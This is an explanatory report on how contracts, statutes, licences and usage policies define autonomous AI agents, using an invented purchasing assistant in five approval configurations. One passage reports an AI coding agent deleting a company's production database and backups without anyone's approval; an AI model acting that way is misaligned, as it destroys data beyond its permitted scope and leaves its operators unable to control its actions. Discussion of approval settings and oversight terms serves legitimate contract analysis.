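# How contracts, procurement rules and usage policies define an autonomous AI agent

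## Why contracts define AI agents, and how agent software works

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out steps towards a goal, usually by operating other software. For example, software that compares six paper suppliers, picks one and sends it an order is an agent, but a chatbot that answers a question about printer paper is not. Sales contracts, government purchasing rules and acceptable-use policies (a supplier's rules on what customers may do with its product) now set duties, bans and prices for AI systems that act on their own, so each document needs to define which systems it covers.

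The line is hard to draw because autonomy depends on the ordinary software around an AI model as well as the model itself. With different software, the same model can draft an order for a clerk to check or buy goods all night with nobody watching. Customers can often change that software with a setting.

### What hangs on the definition

Under many standard terms, the customer carries the risk when an agent acts wrongly, according to *Agentic AI* (2026), a briefing for buyers by the law firm Clifford Chance. Software suppliers typically provide their products "as is", cap their liability at the fees the customer has paid, and exclude lost profits and lost data, which are the losses a faulty agent is most likely to cause. The briefing's examples include an agent that sends wrong orders to a company's suppliers and a coding agent that deletes a database. Lander & Rogers' *Agentic AI contracts*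 describes a database deletion reported in late April 2026. The founder of PocketOS, which supplies software to rental businesses, said on social media that an AI coding agent had deleted the company's production database and its volume-level backups without anyone's approval.

AI developers' own terms follow the same pattern. OpenAI's *Service terms*, as updated on 13 November 2026, make users responsible for the actions of "dots and related agentic features" (dots are OpenAI's personal agents), for suitable oversight, and for any purchases. The terms don't define "agentic features". Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit each party's liability, outside the indemnities, to the fees of the previous twelve months. If a company had paid Anthropic $3,000 over the year and its agent ordered $80,000 worth of the wrong desks, the company could recover at most $3,000 from Anthropic under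 that clause, even if it could prove that Anthropic was at fault.

If the customer bears all the risk, it hardly matters whether the software that caused a loss counts as an AI agent. The definition starts to matter when a customer negotiates better terms. *Agentic AI*, a drafting note by the US law firm Vorys, offers a sample clause in which the supplier covers losses from an "unauthorized AI Agent action" if the supplier broke its commitments or its safeguards failed. If a customer's purchasing software falls outside the contract's definition of "AI Agent", the clause doesn't cover losses caused by that software.

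Bans work in the same way. Vorys suggests a list of acts that the parties may forbid altogether, such as communicating with a regulator, modifying security controls, or accepting click-through legal terms on the customer's behalf. The last of these would stop a purchasing agent from buying at any web shop that makes buyers accept its terms at checkout, so whoever drafts such a clause needs to know which software it will affect.

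Contracts can also include duties to keep and disclose records. Buddle Findlay, a New Zealand law firm, advises customers to make suppliers log an agent's actions in enough detail for a later review, because with an agent "the human may only find out afterwards". Customers have a practical reason to want the log because, as Clifford Chance points out, they must justify the agent's behaviour to regulators, auditors and courts.

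The definition of an agent affects prices only under some pricing models. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, customers pay for use at published rates, so software that calls the model 300 times costs more than a person who calls it three times, whether or not the software counts as an agent. The definition matters more when licences limit use. An article in the National Law Review warns that agent "users" are likely to process far more transactions than people do, and so may breach those limits. A seller worried about this has a reason to price agents separately, and then needs a rule for identifying them.

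### The loop, the scaffold and the approval setting

The models inside current agents take in text (and often images) and produce text. A model cannot place an order on its own. Ordinary software, which engineers call a scaffold or harness, turns it into an agent by giving it tools, memory, permissions and a loop in which to act.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The same loop would drive a purchasing agent. Say an office manager types "order 40 reams of A4, cheapest supplier, delivery by Friday". The scaffold combines this request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, perhaps one that searches catalogues and one that submits orders, and sends all of this as text to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a catalogue search. The scaffold checks whether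 the call needs someone's consent. If it doesn't, or if consent is given, the tool runs, and the scaffold adds the result to the text and queries the model again. The model might then request a price check with a second supplier, then a third, and eventually an order. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user with no tool request. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in response to one instruction from a person before the loop ends.

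The part of a scaffold that matters most to lawyers is the approval setting, which decides which actions wait for a person's consent. It is separate from the limits on what the agent can reach. In its Codex documentation, OpenAI distinguishes the sandbox mode, which determines what Codex can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must ask first.

Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes several levels of autonomy for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In Manual mode, Claude Code stops before most file edits, shell commands and network requests. In plan mode, it investigates and writes a plan, and a user who approves the plan can then let it work without routine prompts. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions in place of the user. In bypassPermissions mode, almost everything runs without review. A user at a terminal can cycle through these modes mid-session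 by pressing Shift+Tab, though bypassPermissions is included only if the user enabled it at the start. One keystroke may therefore move the software into a different legal category, even though the model and the contract stay the same.

Suppliers can also change the setting. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several subscription plans would start in auto mode from 14 August 2026. Customers who had never chosen a setting went from human review to review by a model, and received a notice inside the product.

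This split of control also complicates the argument over who should pay. According to a column on the legal site Above the Law, the provider typically controls the model, its guardrails and its updates, while the customer controls which systems the agent connects to and what instructions it receives. Under the column's proposal, each would be responsible for what it controls. Responsibility for a default approval setting is hard to assign this way because the provider chooses the setting and the customer can override it.

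### The purchasing assistant in five configurations

One example system makes it possible to compare definitions. The purchasing assistant is an invented product that compares suppliers and orders goods for a company. Its owner can run it in five ways:

1. The assistant drafts an order, and a person places it.
2. The assistant places each order, but only after a person has approved that order.
3. A person approves a plan, such as restocking three offices for the winter, and the assistant carries out the many steps.
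4. A second AI model approves the steps.
5. The assistant runs on a schedule within a spending limit, and a person can read the log.

All five configurations can use the same model. Only Configuration 1 lacks a tool for submitting orders. The other four differ in who approves what, and when.

Real systems come close to each of these. Amazon Business' *Autonomous procurement* (2026), a vendor's guide for purchasing departments, recommends that companies give the software more authority in stages. At first it only reports on the data. Later it suggests purchases, then makes them once someone approves, and finally buys on its own within set limits. The last three stages correspond roughly to drafting, order-by-order approval and scheduled buying.

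The *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a technical standard for purchases by shopping agents, builds a similar distinction into the payment itself. In its "Human Present" mode, the user sees the final checkout and approves it. In "Human Not Present" mode, the user approves a set of constraints in advance, the agent later signs a specific purchase with its own cryptographic key, and the merchant's software checks that purchase against the constraints. Under the protocol's own definition, a participant is "agentic" if a language model handles its communications, so the shopping agent is agentic in both modes.

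Configuration 4, in which a second model approves steps, already exists in coding tools. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a feature that sends Codex's approval requests to a separate Codex agent whose narrower job is to review them. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". That is a fair technical description, since the main agent gains no access to anything that was previously off limits. But if a contract requires human review, the swap is a problem because it replaces the human reviewer with a model. Auto-review also covers only the actions that would otherwise have paused for a person's approval. Routine actions inside the sandbox go ahead without review, so a customer told that "a second model approves the steps" might assume that it reviews more steps than it does.

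### Five tests for an agent

Most definitions in contracts and policies use one of five tests, or a mixture of them. The sample sentences below are invented and much simpler than real definitions.

A *capability test* depends on what the software can do, as in "AI Agent means software that can plan or start actions towards a goal." This definition covers all five configurations, including the drafting aid, which plans its comparison of suppliers but never buys anything. Narrower wording, such as software that "can place orders", would exclude the drafting aid. Changing the approval setting does not affect the classification, so an assistant with an ordering tool is an agent even if a person checks every order. This makes the definition stable, but it also means that closely supervised software is included.

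A *review test* depends on whether a person reviewed the action before it took effect: "AI Agent means software whose actions take effect before a natural person has reviewed each one." Configurations 3, 4 and 5 meet this definition. Without "each one", the owner of configuration 3 could argue that approving the plan was enough review. Without "natural person", configuration 4 might be excluded on the ground that the second model did the reviewing.

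A *reliance test* measures how much a decision depends on the system's output: "AI Agent means software whose output is the sole or main basis for a purchasing decision." Scheduled buying and approval by a second model clearly qualify. Configuration 3 normally qualifies too, because a person who approved only a general plan has usually left the choice of supplier to the software. For the first two configurations, the answer depends on what the person does, so inspecting the software can't settle it. A clerk makes the decision if they compare the quotes, but arguably not if they click "approve" out of habit. By Anthropic's count, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts.

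Website owners tend to care instead about who is operating the account. An *access test* might read: "AI Agent means software that operates an account or interface in place of a person." Configurations 2 to 5 all qualify because the software submits the order to the supplier's site, even if a person approves it behind the scenes. The drafting aid qualifies only if it visits suppliers' sites for its prices rather than taking them from a spreadsheet.

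Finally, a *product test* lists kinds of product: "AI Agent means any chatbot, copilot or agentic system." All five configurations are one product, so the test gives the same result for each. If the vendor sells the assistant as an agentic system, the test covers even the version that only drafts, but if the vendor sells it as "procurement software", the parties will argue about whether any version counts.

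| Test | 1: drafts only | 2: person approves each order | 3: person approves plan | 4: second model approves | 5: scheduled, with limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Review | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reliance | Depends on the person | Depends on the person | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Access | Only if it visits suppliers' sites | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
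| Product | Depends on the label | Depends on the label | Depends on the label | Depends on the label | Depends on the label |

The tests give fairly similar results for unattended buying but different results for configuration 2, which a cautious company might well start with. In that configuration, the assistant would count as an agent on a supplier's website but as an ordinary tool under a contract with a review test.

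### How a web page becomes a contract term

Many of these definitions appear on web pages that nobody signs. They bind the customer through incorporation by reference, where the main contract refers to another document and makes it part of the agreement. Anthropic's commercial terms incorporate its Usage Policy this way, and OpenAI's *Business Terms* incorporate OpenAI's Usage Policies and any other written policies the company provides.

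In the United States, a contract can bring in a linked usage policy only if the customer has accepted the contract and the contract points to the right page. Butler, White and colleagues (2026), in *From Click to Contract*, report that recent rulings in four federal appeals circuits and in California's appellate courts enforce online terms if users had reasonably conspicuous notice and took an action to accept. Mintz's *Enforcing Click-Through and URL Terms* (2021) warns that incorporating the terms of service at one web address does not bring in an acceptable-use policy at another address on the same site, so the drafter has to name both. Even after linked terms become part of the contract, the supplier can often change them. Anthropic, for example, may update its terms with effect 30 days after posting. A definition of an agent can therefore change during the contract.

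Contract documents sometimes contradict each other, and an order-of-precedence clause determines which one prevails. OpenAI's Service Terms prevail over the customer's main agreement. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* likewise prevail over its general terms for the services they cover. Government buyers set their own order. In the US General Services Administration's clause *552.212-4*, the schedule of goods and services comes first, and addenda, the usual place for a supplier's licence terms, come fourth. BSA, a software industry group, has objected to a proposed government-wide clause that would rank an unspecified set of other contract clauses above commercial licence terms.

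A precedence clause helps only where two texts conflict. Suppose a negotiated contract uses a review test for its indemnity, and the incorporated policy uses a capability test for its bans. These definitions don't conflict, because each can govern its own document. The purchasing assistant in configuration 2 would then count as an agent under the policy's bans but not under the contract's indemnity.

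Contract terms also pass down the supply chain through flow-down clauses, which require a main contractor to put the same terms in its subcontracts. If a government department imposes an AI clause on a contractor, and the contractor licenses the purchasing assistant from a software firm that rents its model from an AI developer, flow-down can apply the department's definition to both the firm and the developer, even if neither dealt with the department. Suppliers pass terms on to users in a similar way. OpenAI's Service Terms require customers who build on its voice-generation feature to impose certain rules on their own users, and Anthropic's terms for government orders through the reseller Carahsoft apply its Usage Policy to the agency that uses the model.

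## Older definitions: electronic agents in contract law and bots in software licences

Legal definitions of software agents predate the AI agents they now cover. Contract law needed a definition in the 1990s, when companies had their computers send each other orders. Software vendors needed one for pricing, because customers had begun using programs to do the work of employees who held software licences.

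### Electronic agents in US law

Contract law in the United States is mostly state law, and states often copy it from model statutes. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote one for electronic commerce, the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), and recommended it to every state. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated tool that someone uses to start an action, or to respond to electronic records or performances, independently and, wholly or partly, "without review or action by an individual". The West Virginia Legislature, for example, enacted this definition.

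The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has almost the same definition, but the text on GovInfo adds that the review or action must be missing "at the time of the action or response". This matters for configuration 3 of the purchasing assistant. Suppose a manager approves the winter restocking plan on Monday and the assistant orders heaters on Thursday. Under the state wording, the two sides could argue about whether Monday's approval was a review of Thursday's order. Under the federal wording, it is much harder to argue that it was, because nobody looked at the order when it went out.

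Both statutes apply a review test to each act separately. In configuration 2, a person approves the order, so the assistant is probably not an electronic agent when it submits it. It may still be one when it sends a supplier a quote request that nobody checked first. Configuration 4 qualifies because the reviewing model isn't an individual, and scheduled buying qualifies easily.

Under section 14 of the Uniform Act, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The commissioners explain in their comments that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. Section 9 then attributes the resulting records to the person whose act produced them, and a person's acts include those of their electronic agent. One of the examples is a computer that issues a purchase order when it receives certain inventory information,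 which is configuration 5 without the AI model. If the assistant orders 400 chairs overnight, the order is therefore treated by default as its owner's.

The owner would be in the same position if a clerk had placed the order. The same party is bound in all five configurations, so a court rarely needs to decide whether the software was an electronic agent.

The Uniform Act has an exception for an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. For example, a sole trader who means to quote the purchasing assistant $90 a chair but types $9 can escape the deal if the software gave no chance to correct the mistake, provided the trader reports it promptly, returns any payment and has not benefited from it. The parties cannot waive this right by contract. But if a person at the buying company approved the order, as in configuration 2, the buyer could argue that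 the trader was not dealing with an electronic agent. The exception does not cover errors by the assistant itself. The comments treat these as system errors, and the general law of mistake applies unless the parties had agreed a procedure for catching errors.

The commissioners describe an electronic agent as "a tool of that person" who employs it, with "no independent volition of its own". Because this law treats an electronic agent as a kind of tool, it doesn't recognise the contrast a vendor draws by calling its product "a tool, not an agent".

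The commissioners thought it conceivable that, within the Act's useful life, electronic agents would "act autonomously, and not just automatically". They suggested that courts could then interpret the definition to recognise the new capabilities, but didn't say what that would change. A court might simply apply the definition to software that learns. Releasing owners from orders they hadn't foreseen would be a much bigger step, and nothing in the comment requires it.

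### The UNCITRAL Model Law

UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, offers newer wording in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in July 2024 and published with a guide the following year. A model law binds nobody until a country enacts it. However, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, more than 100 jurisdictions have adopted UNCITRAL's older law on electronic commerce, and a new Commonwealth model law is meant to help countries adopt the later ones.

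The Model Law drops the word "agent" and instead defines an "automated system" as a computer system that can carry out actions "without the necessary review or intervention of a natural person". The guide explains that, without the word "necessary", a system might fall outside the definition merely because somebody oversees it.

Because of that word, the test is whether the system can act without a person's review, not whether a person actually reviews its actions. In configuration 2, the assistant could place orders alone, and it waits for approval only because its owner chose that setting. It is therefore an automated system under the Model Law, even though it is probably not an electronic agent under the Uniform Act when it submits an approved order. A vendor that permanently locked the approval setting could argue that a person's review had become necessary, and the guide doesn't settle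 that case.

Configuration 1, the drafting aid, has no tool for submitting orders, but if it emails suppliers to ask for prices, the Model Law can still apply to those emails. An "action" includes any operation on which a party may wish to rely in contracting, and the formation of a contract includes negotiation.

According to the guide, UNCITRAL also avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" because they might imply that a system has an independent will. The definition does not mention intelligence. It covers systems whether or not they always give the same output for the same input, so both an old stock-control script and an AI model fit.

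Like the American statutes, the Model Law protects contracts that no person reviewed, but it has a fuller rule for attributing the software's actions to someone. The parties can agree on a procedure for this. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who used the system to carry it out. The guide lists facts that may help identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its operating parameters and who benefited. This is useful for AI agents because the software often runs on a vendor's servers. A company that uses a hosted purchasing assistant is still the buyer, and the Model Law leaves any claim the company has against the vendor to other law.

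An unexpected action doesn't break that link, but the other party may not be able to rely on it. Suppose the assistant has ordered 40 reams of paper every month for two years and one night orders 40,000. Under article 8, the supplier cannot rely on the order if the buyer could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the buyer didn't expect it. The parties can agree otherwise. The Uniform Act has no equivalent rule for errors by the buyer's software, so article 8 is more useful to anyone running configuration 5.

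### *Mobley v. Workday*

American discrimination law uses "agent" differently, to mean a person or company that acts for an employer. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through software from Workday, a vendor of human-resources systems, and been turned down every time. He sued Workday rather than the employers. The federal statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, so Workday could be liable if it was the employers' agent.

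In July 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let that theory go ahead in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Judge Rita Lin accepted, for the purposes of the motion, Mobley's account that the software was "not simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth" but recommending some applicants and rejecting others. One rejection reached Mobley at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which supported an inference that no person had made the decision.

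Lin contrasted this with an employer that sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over forty. The spreadsheet's vendor is not the employer's agent, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. An email provider is not an agent either when an employer uses its service to send rejections. Whether a vendor is an agent depends on the function the employer has handed over, not on whether software or a person performs it.

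The judge also worried about a gap in liability. At the hearing, she asked about a vendor whose tool secretly screened out graduates of historically black colleges. The employers wouldn't know, so they wouldn't be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor couldn't be liable as their agent, it seemed nobody would be liable.

Workday then argued that its software does not recommend or screen out applicants. The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (May 2025) contrasted this with the company's website, which advertised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations". One Workday feature rates how well an applicant's skills match the job posting, using labels such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The court said that taking part in a decision covers more than automatic rejection, so even a "low" score passed to an employer could count as a denied recommendation.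 The group excluded applicants whom the software had sorted only by criteria that the employer alone had chosen, for the same reason as in the spreadsheet example.

The case has continued without a ruling on whether Workday discriminated. According to HR Dive, the company argued in January that the federal age-discrimination statute doesn't let job applicants sue over a practice's unequal effects. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* summed up a 6 March 2026 order on part of the complaint as "not much, carry on". On 22 June, Lin allowed claims under California law and a federal disability claim to proceed, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday responded that its tools do not make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else".

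A vendor whose contract calls its product a tool can still use that contract to settle whether the vendor or the employer ultimately pays. But the contract can't settle whether the vendor was the employer's agent under a discrimination statute, because job applicants never signed it and the court looked at what the software allegedly did. Writing "the customer makes all decisions" in the contract also doesn't help if the vendor's website advertises automated decisions.

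Under *Mobley*, the approval setting matters less than who chose the screening criteria. If the purchasing assistant screened job applicants instead of suppliers and ranked them by a method of its own, the vendor might be an agent even in configuration 1, where a person makes the final choice. If it only applied a rule that the employer wrote, such as "must hold a forklift licence", the vendor would look like the maker of a spreadsheet, even if the software ran all night in configuration 5. This distinction is hard to apply to an AI model, which may receive a short instruction from the employer and supply most of the criteria itself.

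### Bots and licences priced per person

Software vendors faced the problem of defining bots because they charge for each user. A company with 200 employees who each need a licence would save a lot of money if one program logged in and did the work for all of them.

Microsoft's licensing terms divide bots, which are programs that carry out repetitive tasks by operating other applications, into attended and unattended. An attended bot helps a person on their own workstation, runs while they are working there, and starts only when they explicitly trigger it. Any bot that doesn't strictly meet this description is unattended. Microsoft sells a separate licence for unattended bots, which customers therefore have to buy in doubtful cases too.

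The purchasing assistant could be an attended bot in configuration 1 or 2 if it runs on a clerk's computer while the clerk sits there. If it runs on a server, it is not attended, even if the clerk approves every order. Configuration 3 begins with an explicit action, but the assistant stops being attended if the manager approves the plan and goes home. The same is true of configuration 4. In configuration 5 the assistant is never attended, because a schedule triggers it. The definition may not cover the assistant at all, because Microsoft wrote it for bots that work through the screen, clicking buttons as a person would, whereas many AI agents use an API, which lets one program send instructions to another.

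Microsoft's rule on multiplexing closes a different loophole. Multiplexing means putting hardware or software between people and a product so that fewer of them connect to it directly. Under the rule, this does not reduce the number of licences the customer needs. If 50 employees send requests to the purchasing assistant, and it reaches a Microsoft product through a single account, the company still has to count all 50 employees. The rule works well when people make the requests, but it gives no obvious number for configuration 5, in which the assistant may act because stock has run low, without a request from anyone.

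The best-known English case on this kind of pricing is *SAP v Diageo*, which the High Court decided in February 2017. Diageo, the drinks company, used SAP's business software under a contract that priced access by named user. It then built two systems on Salesforce's platform, one for its sales staff and one for customers to order drinks online. Both exchanged data with the SAP software through an SAP integration product that Diageo had also licensed. SAP claimed more than £54 million in additional fees.

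Mrs Justice O'Farrell held that the sales staff and the customers were using SAP's software indirectly. The contract required named-user licences for both direct and indirect access, even though Diageo had paid for the integration product. Many of those customers had previously phoned a call centre, where an employee typed in the order, so Diageo had in effect replaced a few licensed users with thousands of unlicensed ones. The judge left the amount owed to be decided at a later stage.

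Under similar wording, employees who reach the software through an AI agent would still be counted. In configurations 2 and 3, the people who send or approve requests may need a licence. Configuration 5 again has no obvious person to count, because a named user is an individual and a program isn't. In 2018, SAP began to offer the alternative of charging for certain documents that outside systems create in its software, such as orders, whether a person or a program placed them. SAP's 2026 API policy, which covers AI systems that call its software, controls access separately.

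Newer licences for AI agents have mostly moved away from charging per person. Salesforce first charged $2 for each conversation with its Agentforce agents. In May 2025, it introduced a price of ten cents per action, and later that year it began offering large customers a flat fee. With a price per action, the bill depends on how the vendor defines an action, and the approval setting doesn't affect it. A flat fee requires no counting until the contract comes up for renewal, though the parties must still agree which products it includes.

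Licensing each agent, which is roughly how Microsoft treats unattended bots, works like licensing each employee, except that agents are harder to count. If the purchasing assistant starts six copies of itself to compare six suppliers and closes them a minute later, the customer will count one agent and the vendor may count seven.

### One click and a long run

The table applies the older definitions to the purchasing assistant. For the two American statutes, it classifies the act of ordering, and it applies the Microsoft terms on the assumption that the assistant counts as a bot.

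| Definition | 1: drafts only | 2: person approves each order | 3: person approves plan | 4: second model approves | 5: scheduled, with limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic agent, Uniform Act | No | Probably not | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| Electronic agent, E-SIGN | No | Probably not | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Automated system, Model Law | Only for messages it sends | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
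| Vendor as agent, *Mobley* (hiring version) | Depends on who sets the criteria | Depends on who sets the criteria | Depends on who sets the criteria | Depends on who sets the criteria | Depends on who sets the criteria |
| Unattended bot, Microsoft | Not if it runs beside the user | Not if it runs beside the user | Yes, once the user leaves | Yes, once the user leaves | Yes |

The contract-law wording suits current AI agents better than the licence terms do, because it doesn't mention screens, workstations or repetitive tasks. It covers an AI model running in a loop as easily as the ordering systems of 1999.

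The Uniform Act's definition is hard to apply to configuration 3. A manager clicks "approve" once, and over the next two days the assistant makes 300 tool calls and places 26 orders. On a literal reading, the click is an "action by an individual", which could take the whole run outside the definition. In their comments, however, the commissioners describe an electronic agent as software that operates without its user's further attention once the user has activated it. On that reading, a click that merely starts the software doesn't count. But approving a detailed plan is more than starting the software, and the commissioners don't say how detailed a plan must be before approving it amounts to reviewing the orders.

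The uncertainty matters little in a dispute over whether the 26 orders are binding, because the company is bound either way. It would matter more in an indemnity that covers only the acts of an "electronic agent". A customer who wants that indemnity to cover the 26 orders should ask for the federal wording, which depends on whether a person was involved at the time of each order.

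## Negotiated agreements between AI vendors and business customers

A company that negotiates with an AI vendor can write its own definition of an agent instead of using one from a statute. Law firms and template publishers offer sample wording, some for buyers and some for sellers, and the samples differ most on who is responsible for an agent's actions.

### The Vorys definition

Vorys suggests defining an "AI Agent" as any "artificial-intelligence-enabled" component that the vendor supplies or operates and that can "plan, select, sequence, recommend, initiate, or perform" at least one action. The component may work through tools, APIs or other systems, "with or without contemporaneous human instruction".

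The words "can" and "or" make this definition very broad. "Can" makes it a test of capability, so the approval setting is irrelevant. "Or" means that any one of the listed verbs is enough. "Recommend" is one of them, so the purchasing assistant is an agent even in configuration 1, where it drafts orders but can't buy anything. A support chatbot that recommends restarting the printer arguably qualifies too. It doesn't need tools, because the definition mentions them only as an example of how an agent might act.

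All five configurations are agents under the Vorys wording. Under the electronic-agent statutes, configuration 2 probably falls outside the definition because a person approves the order, but the closing phrase about human instruction in the Vorys wording rules out that argument.

The definition still excludes some software. An old script that automatically reorders paper when stock runs low isn't "artificial-intelligence-enabled", and an agent that the customer built isn't "supplied or operated by Vendor". The word "component" could also cause pricing problems. In configuration 4, the second model helps select which actions go ahead, so it may count as a separate agent, and a fee charged "per AI Agent" would then apply twice.

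Other drafters have chosen narrower wording. In slides, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) distinguishes a "passive tool", which suggests content with a human in the loop, from an "autonomous agent", which executes tasks with the human out of the loop. Configuration 2 fits neither description, because the assistant executes the order with a person in the loop. Adobe (2026) includes agentic systems "capable of planning, reasoning and calling tools" in its licensing terms for generative AI features. The "and" means that a system must be capable of all three. However, Adobe treats these systems as a kind of "Generative AI Feature", alongside image generators. Most of its rules concern "Output", meaning content provided to the customer, and an order sent to a supplier does not easily fit that definition.

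A definition as wide as Vorys's determines which software the agreement's agent clauses cover, but it includes both risky and harmless software. A second clause distinguishes between them by setting out what the agent may do.

### An authority table for the purchasing assistant

Vorys suggests that the parties sort an agent's actions into four categories. The agent may carry out some actions autonomously, may only recommend others, and needs a person's approval before carrying out a third group. It may neither carry out nor recommend a prohibited action. One agent can have actions in all four categories. For the purchasing assistant, a company and its vendor might agree on the following table (the limits are invented):

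| Action | Category | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Search catalogues and compare prices | Autonomous | None |
| Ask an approved supplier for a quote | Autonomous | The message must state that it is not an order |
| Reorder goods on the approved list | Autonomous | Up to $500 per order and $3,000 per month, including tax and delivery |
| Place any other order with an approved supplier | Human approval | Up to $10,000; a named employee must approve the specific order |
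| Buy from a new supplier, or spend more than $10,000 | Recommend | A person places the order |
| Accept a supplier's click-through terms, or change its own limits | Prohibited | No exceptions |
| Anything not listed | Prohibited | Until both parties agree on a new row |

The table applies a review test to each kind of action. The requirement for "human approval" rules out the second model in configuration 4. The words "the specific order" rule out configuration 3, because a manager who approved a winter restocking plan has not approved each purchase under it. Configuration 5 is allowed only for routine reorders.

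The UK law firm Bristows points out that a system can act within its technical permissions but outside the scope the customer intended. The monthly cap addresses this problem. With only a $500 limit per order, the assistant could spend $4,500 on toner in nine orders without breaking a rule, but the cap would stop it after six. Bristows also advises grading permissions by their consequences, because software that reads data poses less risk than software that sends messages or executes transactions.

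Mayer Brown's *Contracting for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026) divides the rules for agents into two parts. A "delegation of authority" lists what the vendor may and may not use agents to do. For example, it might allow a customer-service agent to offer a repair visit but not a refund. "Policy guardrails" set how the agents must work, including when they must stop and ask a person.

Buddle Findlay adds that the contract should cover how the customer can withdraw the agent's authority and what the vendor owes if the agent exceeds it. A table showing which actions need human approval doesn't cover either point by itself. The customer could ask for the right to move an action from "autonomous" to "human approval" immediately, without the vendor's consent. For emergencies, Morgan Lewis' *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 2)* describes a "kill-switch" right, which lets the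 customer suspend the agent even if the vendor disagrees.

### Templates that treat the agent as a tool

Common Paper's *AI Addendum* is a free standard text for adding AI terms to a software contract. The customer provides "Input", and the AI service may generate "Output", meaning "data, information, or materials". The addendum doesn't define an agent or an action. If the purchasing assistant emails a supplier an order for 400 chairs, the text of the email is Output, but no term covers the act of sending it.

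The addendum still restricts some unattended agents. It bars the customer from using the service for decision-making in a regulated industry "without proper human oversight and review" that follows the law and professional rules. A bank that let the assistant choose its suppliers overnight might breach this term.

GitLaw, which publishes contract templates, based its agreement for sellers of AI agents on Common Paper's texts. In *Launching the Agentic MSA*, GitLaw says that section 1.2 of its own AI addendum covers "Agent Classification and Decision Responsibility". GitLaw holds that an agent should count as a "sophisticated tool" that assists human decision-making, so the customer keeps full responsibility for business decisions, including those carried out through the agent's recommendations.

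This classification always makes the customer responsible once the parties have agreed that a piece of software is an agent. Unlike the Vorys definition, it doesn't help anyone work out whether the software is an agent.

GitLaw's other suggestions also favour the vendor. They include capping damages at twelve months' fees and making customers who fail to maintain required human oversight indemnify the vendor. If a company bought the assistant to run configuration 5 and a supplier sued the vendor over an order that nobody had checked, the company might have to cover the vendor's losses as well as its own.

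GitLaw's pricing advice fits badly with the idea that an agent merely assists people. For customers who want to replace staff, one option is a price per agent, which GitLaw calls the "FTE replacement model" (an FTE is one full-time employee's worth of work). An agent that replaces a purchasing clerk can't also assist that clerk's judgement. GitLaw (2025) also gives the contract a muddled name, "AI Agent MSA - Software License Agreement", where MSA stands for master services agreement.

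Commenters objected to the template in a Hacker News thread started by the user arnon. One said that a hammer's maker is liable only for defects, while a firm that supplies a handyman is also liable if he knocks down the wrong wall. GitLaw's wording puts the vendor in the position of the hammer's maker.

### Terms that treat the agent as a service

Mayer Brown argues that the right kind of contract depends on how much control the customer has over the agent. Products range from general tools that a company uses to build its own agents to finished agents that the customer can barely alter, built for a specific job such as answering suppliers' questions about payments. A vendor of finished agents is closer to providing a service, so Mayer Brown adapts terms from business process outsourcing, in which a company pays another firm's staff to do work such as handling invoices.

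These terms change the warranty first. Outsourcing firms usually promise good and workmanlike service instead of using an "as is" disclaimer. Mayer Brown and Vorys would both extend that promise to an agent's work as if people had done it. A court could then apply a familiar standard, such as whether a competent purchasing clerk would have placed the same order. Bristows instead suggests that the parties describe which kinds of action are within the agent's intended scope, since an agent may respond differently to the same input.

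Performance targets change too. A software contract might require the system to be available 99.99% of the time, but an agent can meet that target and still order the wrong chairs. Faegre Drinker, another law firm, points out that the "output" of an agent is a successfully completed process. It suggests the vendor could run the agent as part of a service. Mayer Brown's sample targets include processing 99% of invoices correctly. If the purchasing assistant met a similar target and placed 2,600 orders a year, 26 could still be wrong, and one of those might cost more than the year's fees. The usual remedy for missing a target is a credit against those fees, so the customer also needs an indemnity.

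Mayer Brown proposes an indemnity under which the vendor covers third-party claims when the agent's autonomous actions breach the delegation of authority or the guardrails. The firm suggests exceptions for the customer's faulty data or misconfiguration, and for actions that the agent referred to a person who approved them.

The exception for approved actions can leave a cautious customer with less protection. Suppose the assistant orders 400 chairs instead of 40, the company refuses delivery and the supplier sues. If the order broke the spending limit in configuration 5, the vendor would cover the claim. If a clerk had approved the same order in configuration 2, the vendor could refuse. Refusing is fair if the clerk saw "400" and clicked anyway, but much less fair if the assistant displayed "40" and submitted 400. A customer could ask for the exception to apply only when the approval request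 described the action accurately.

Logs then serve as evidence about the indemnity as well as helping to explain mistakes. Mayer Brown proposes that the vendor keep decision logs and let the customer audit them. The firm notes that older software contracts often gave the vendor an audit right instead, to check whether customers had exceeded their licences.

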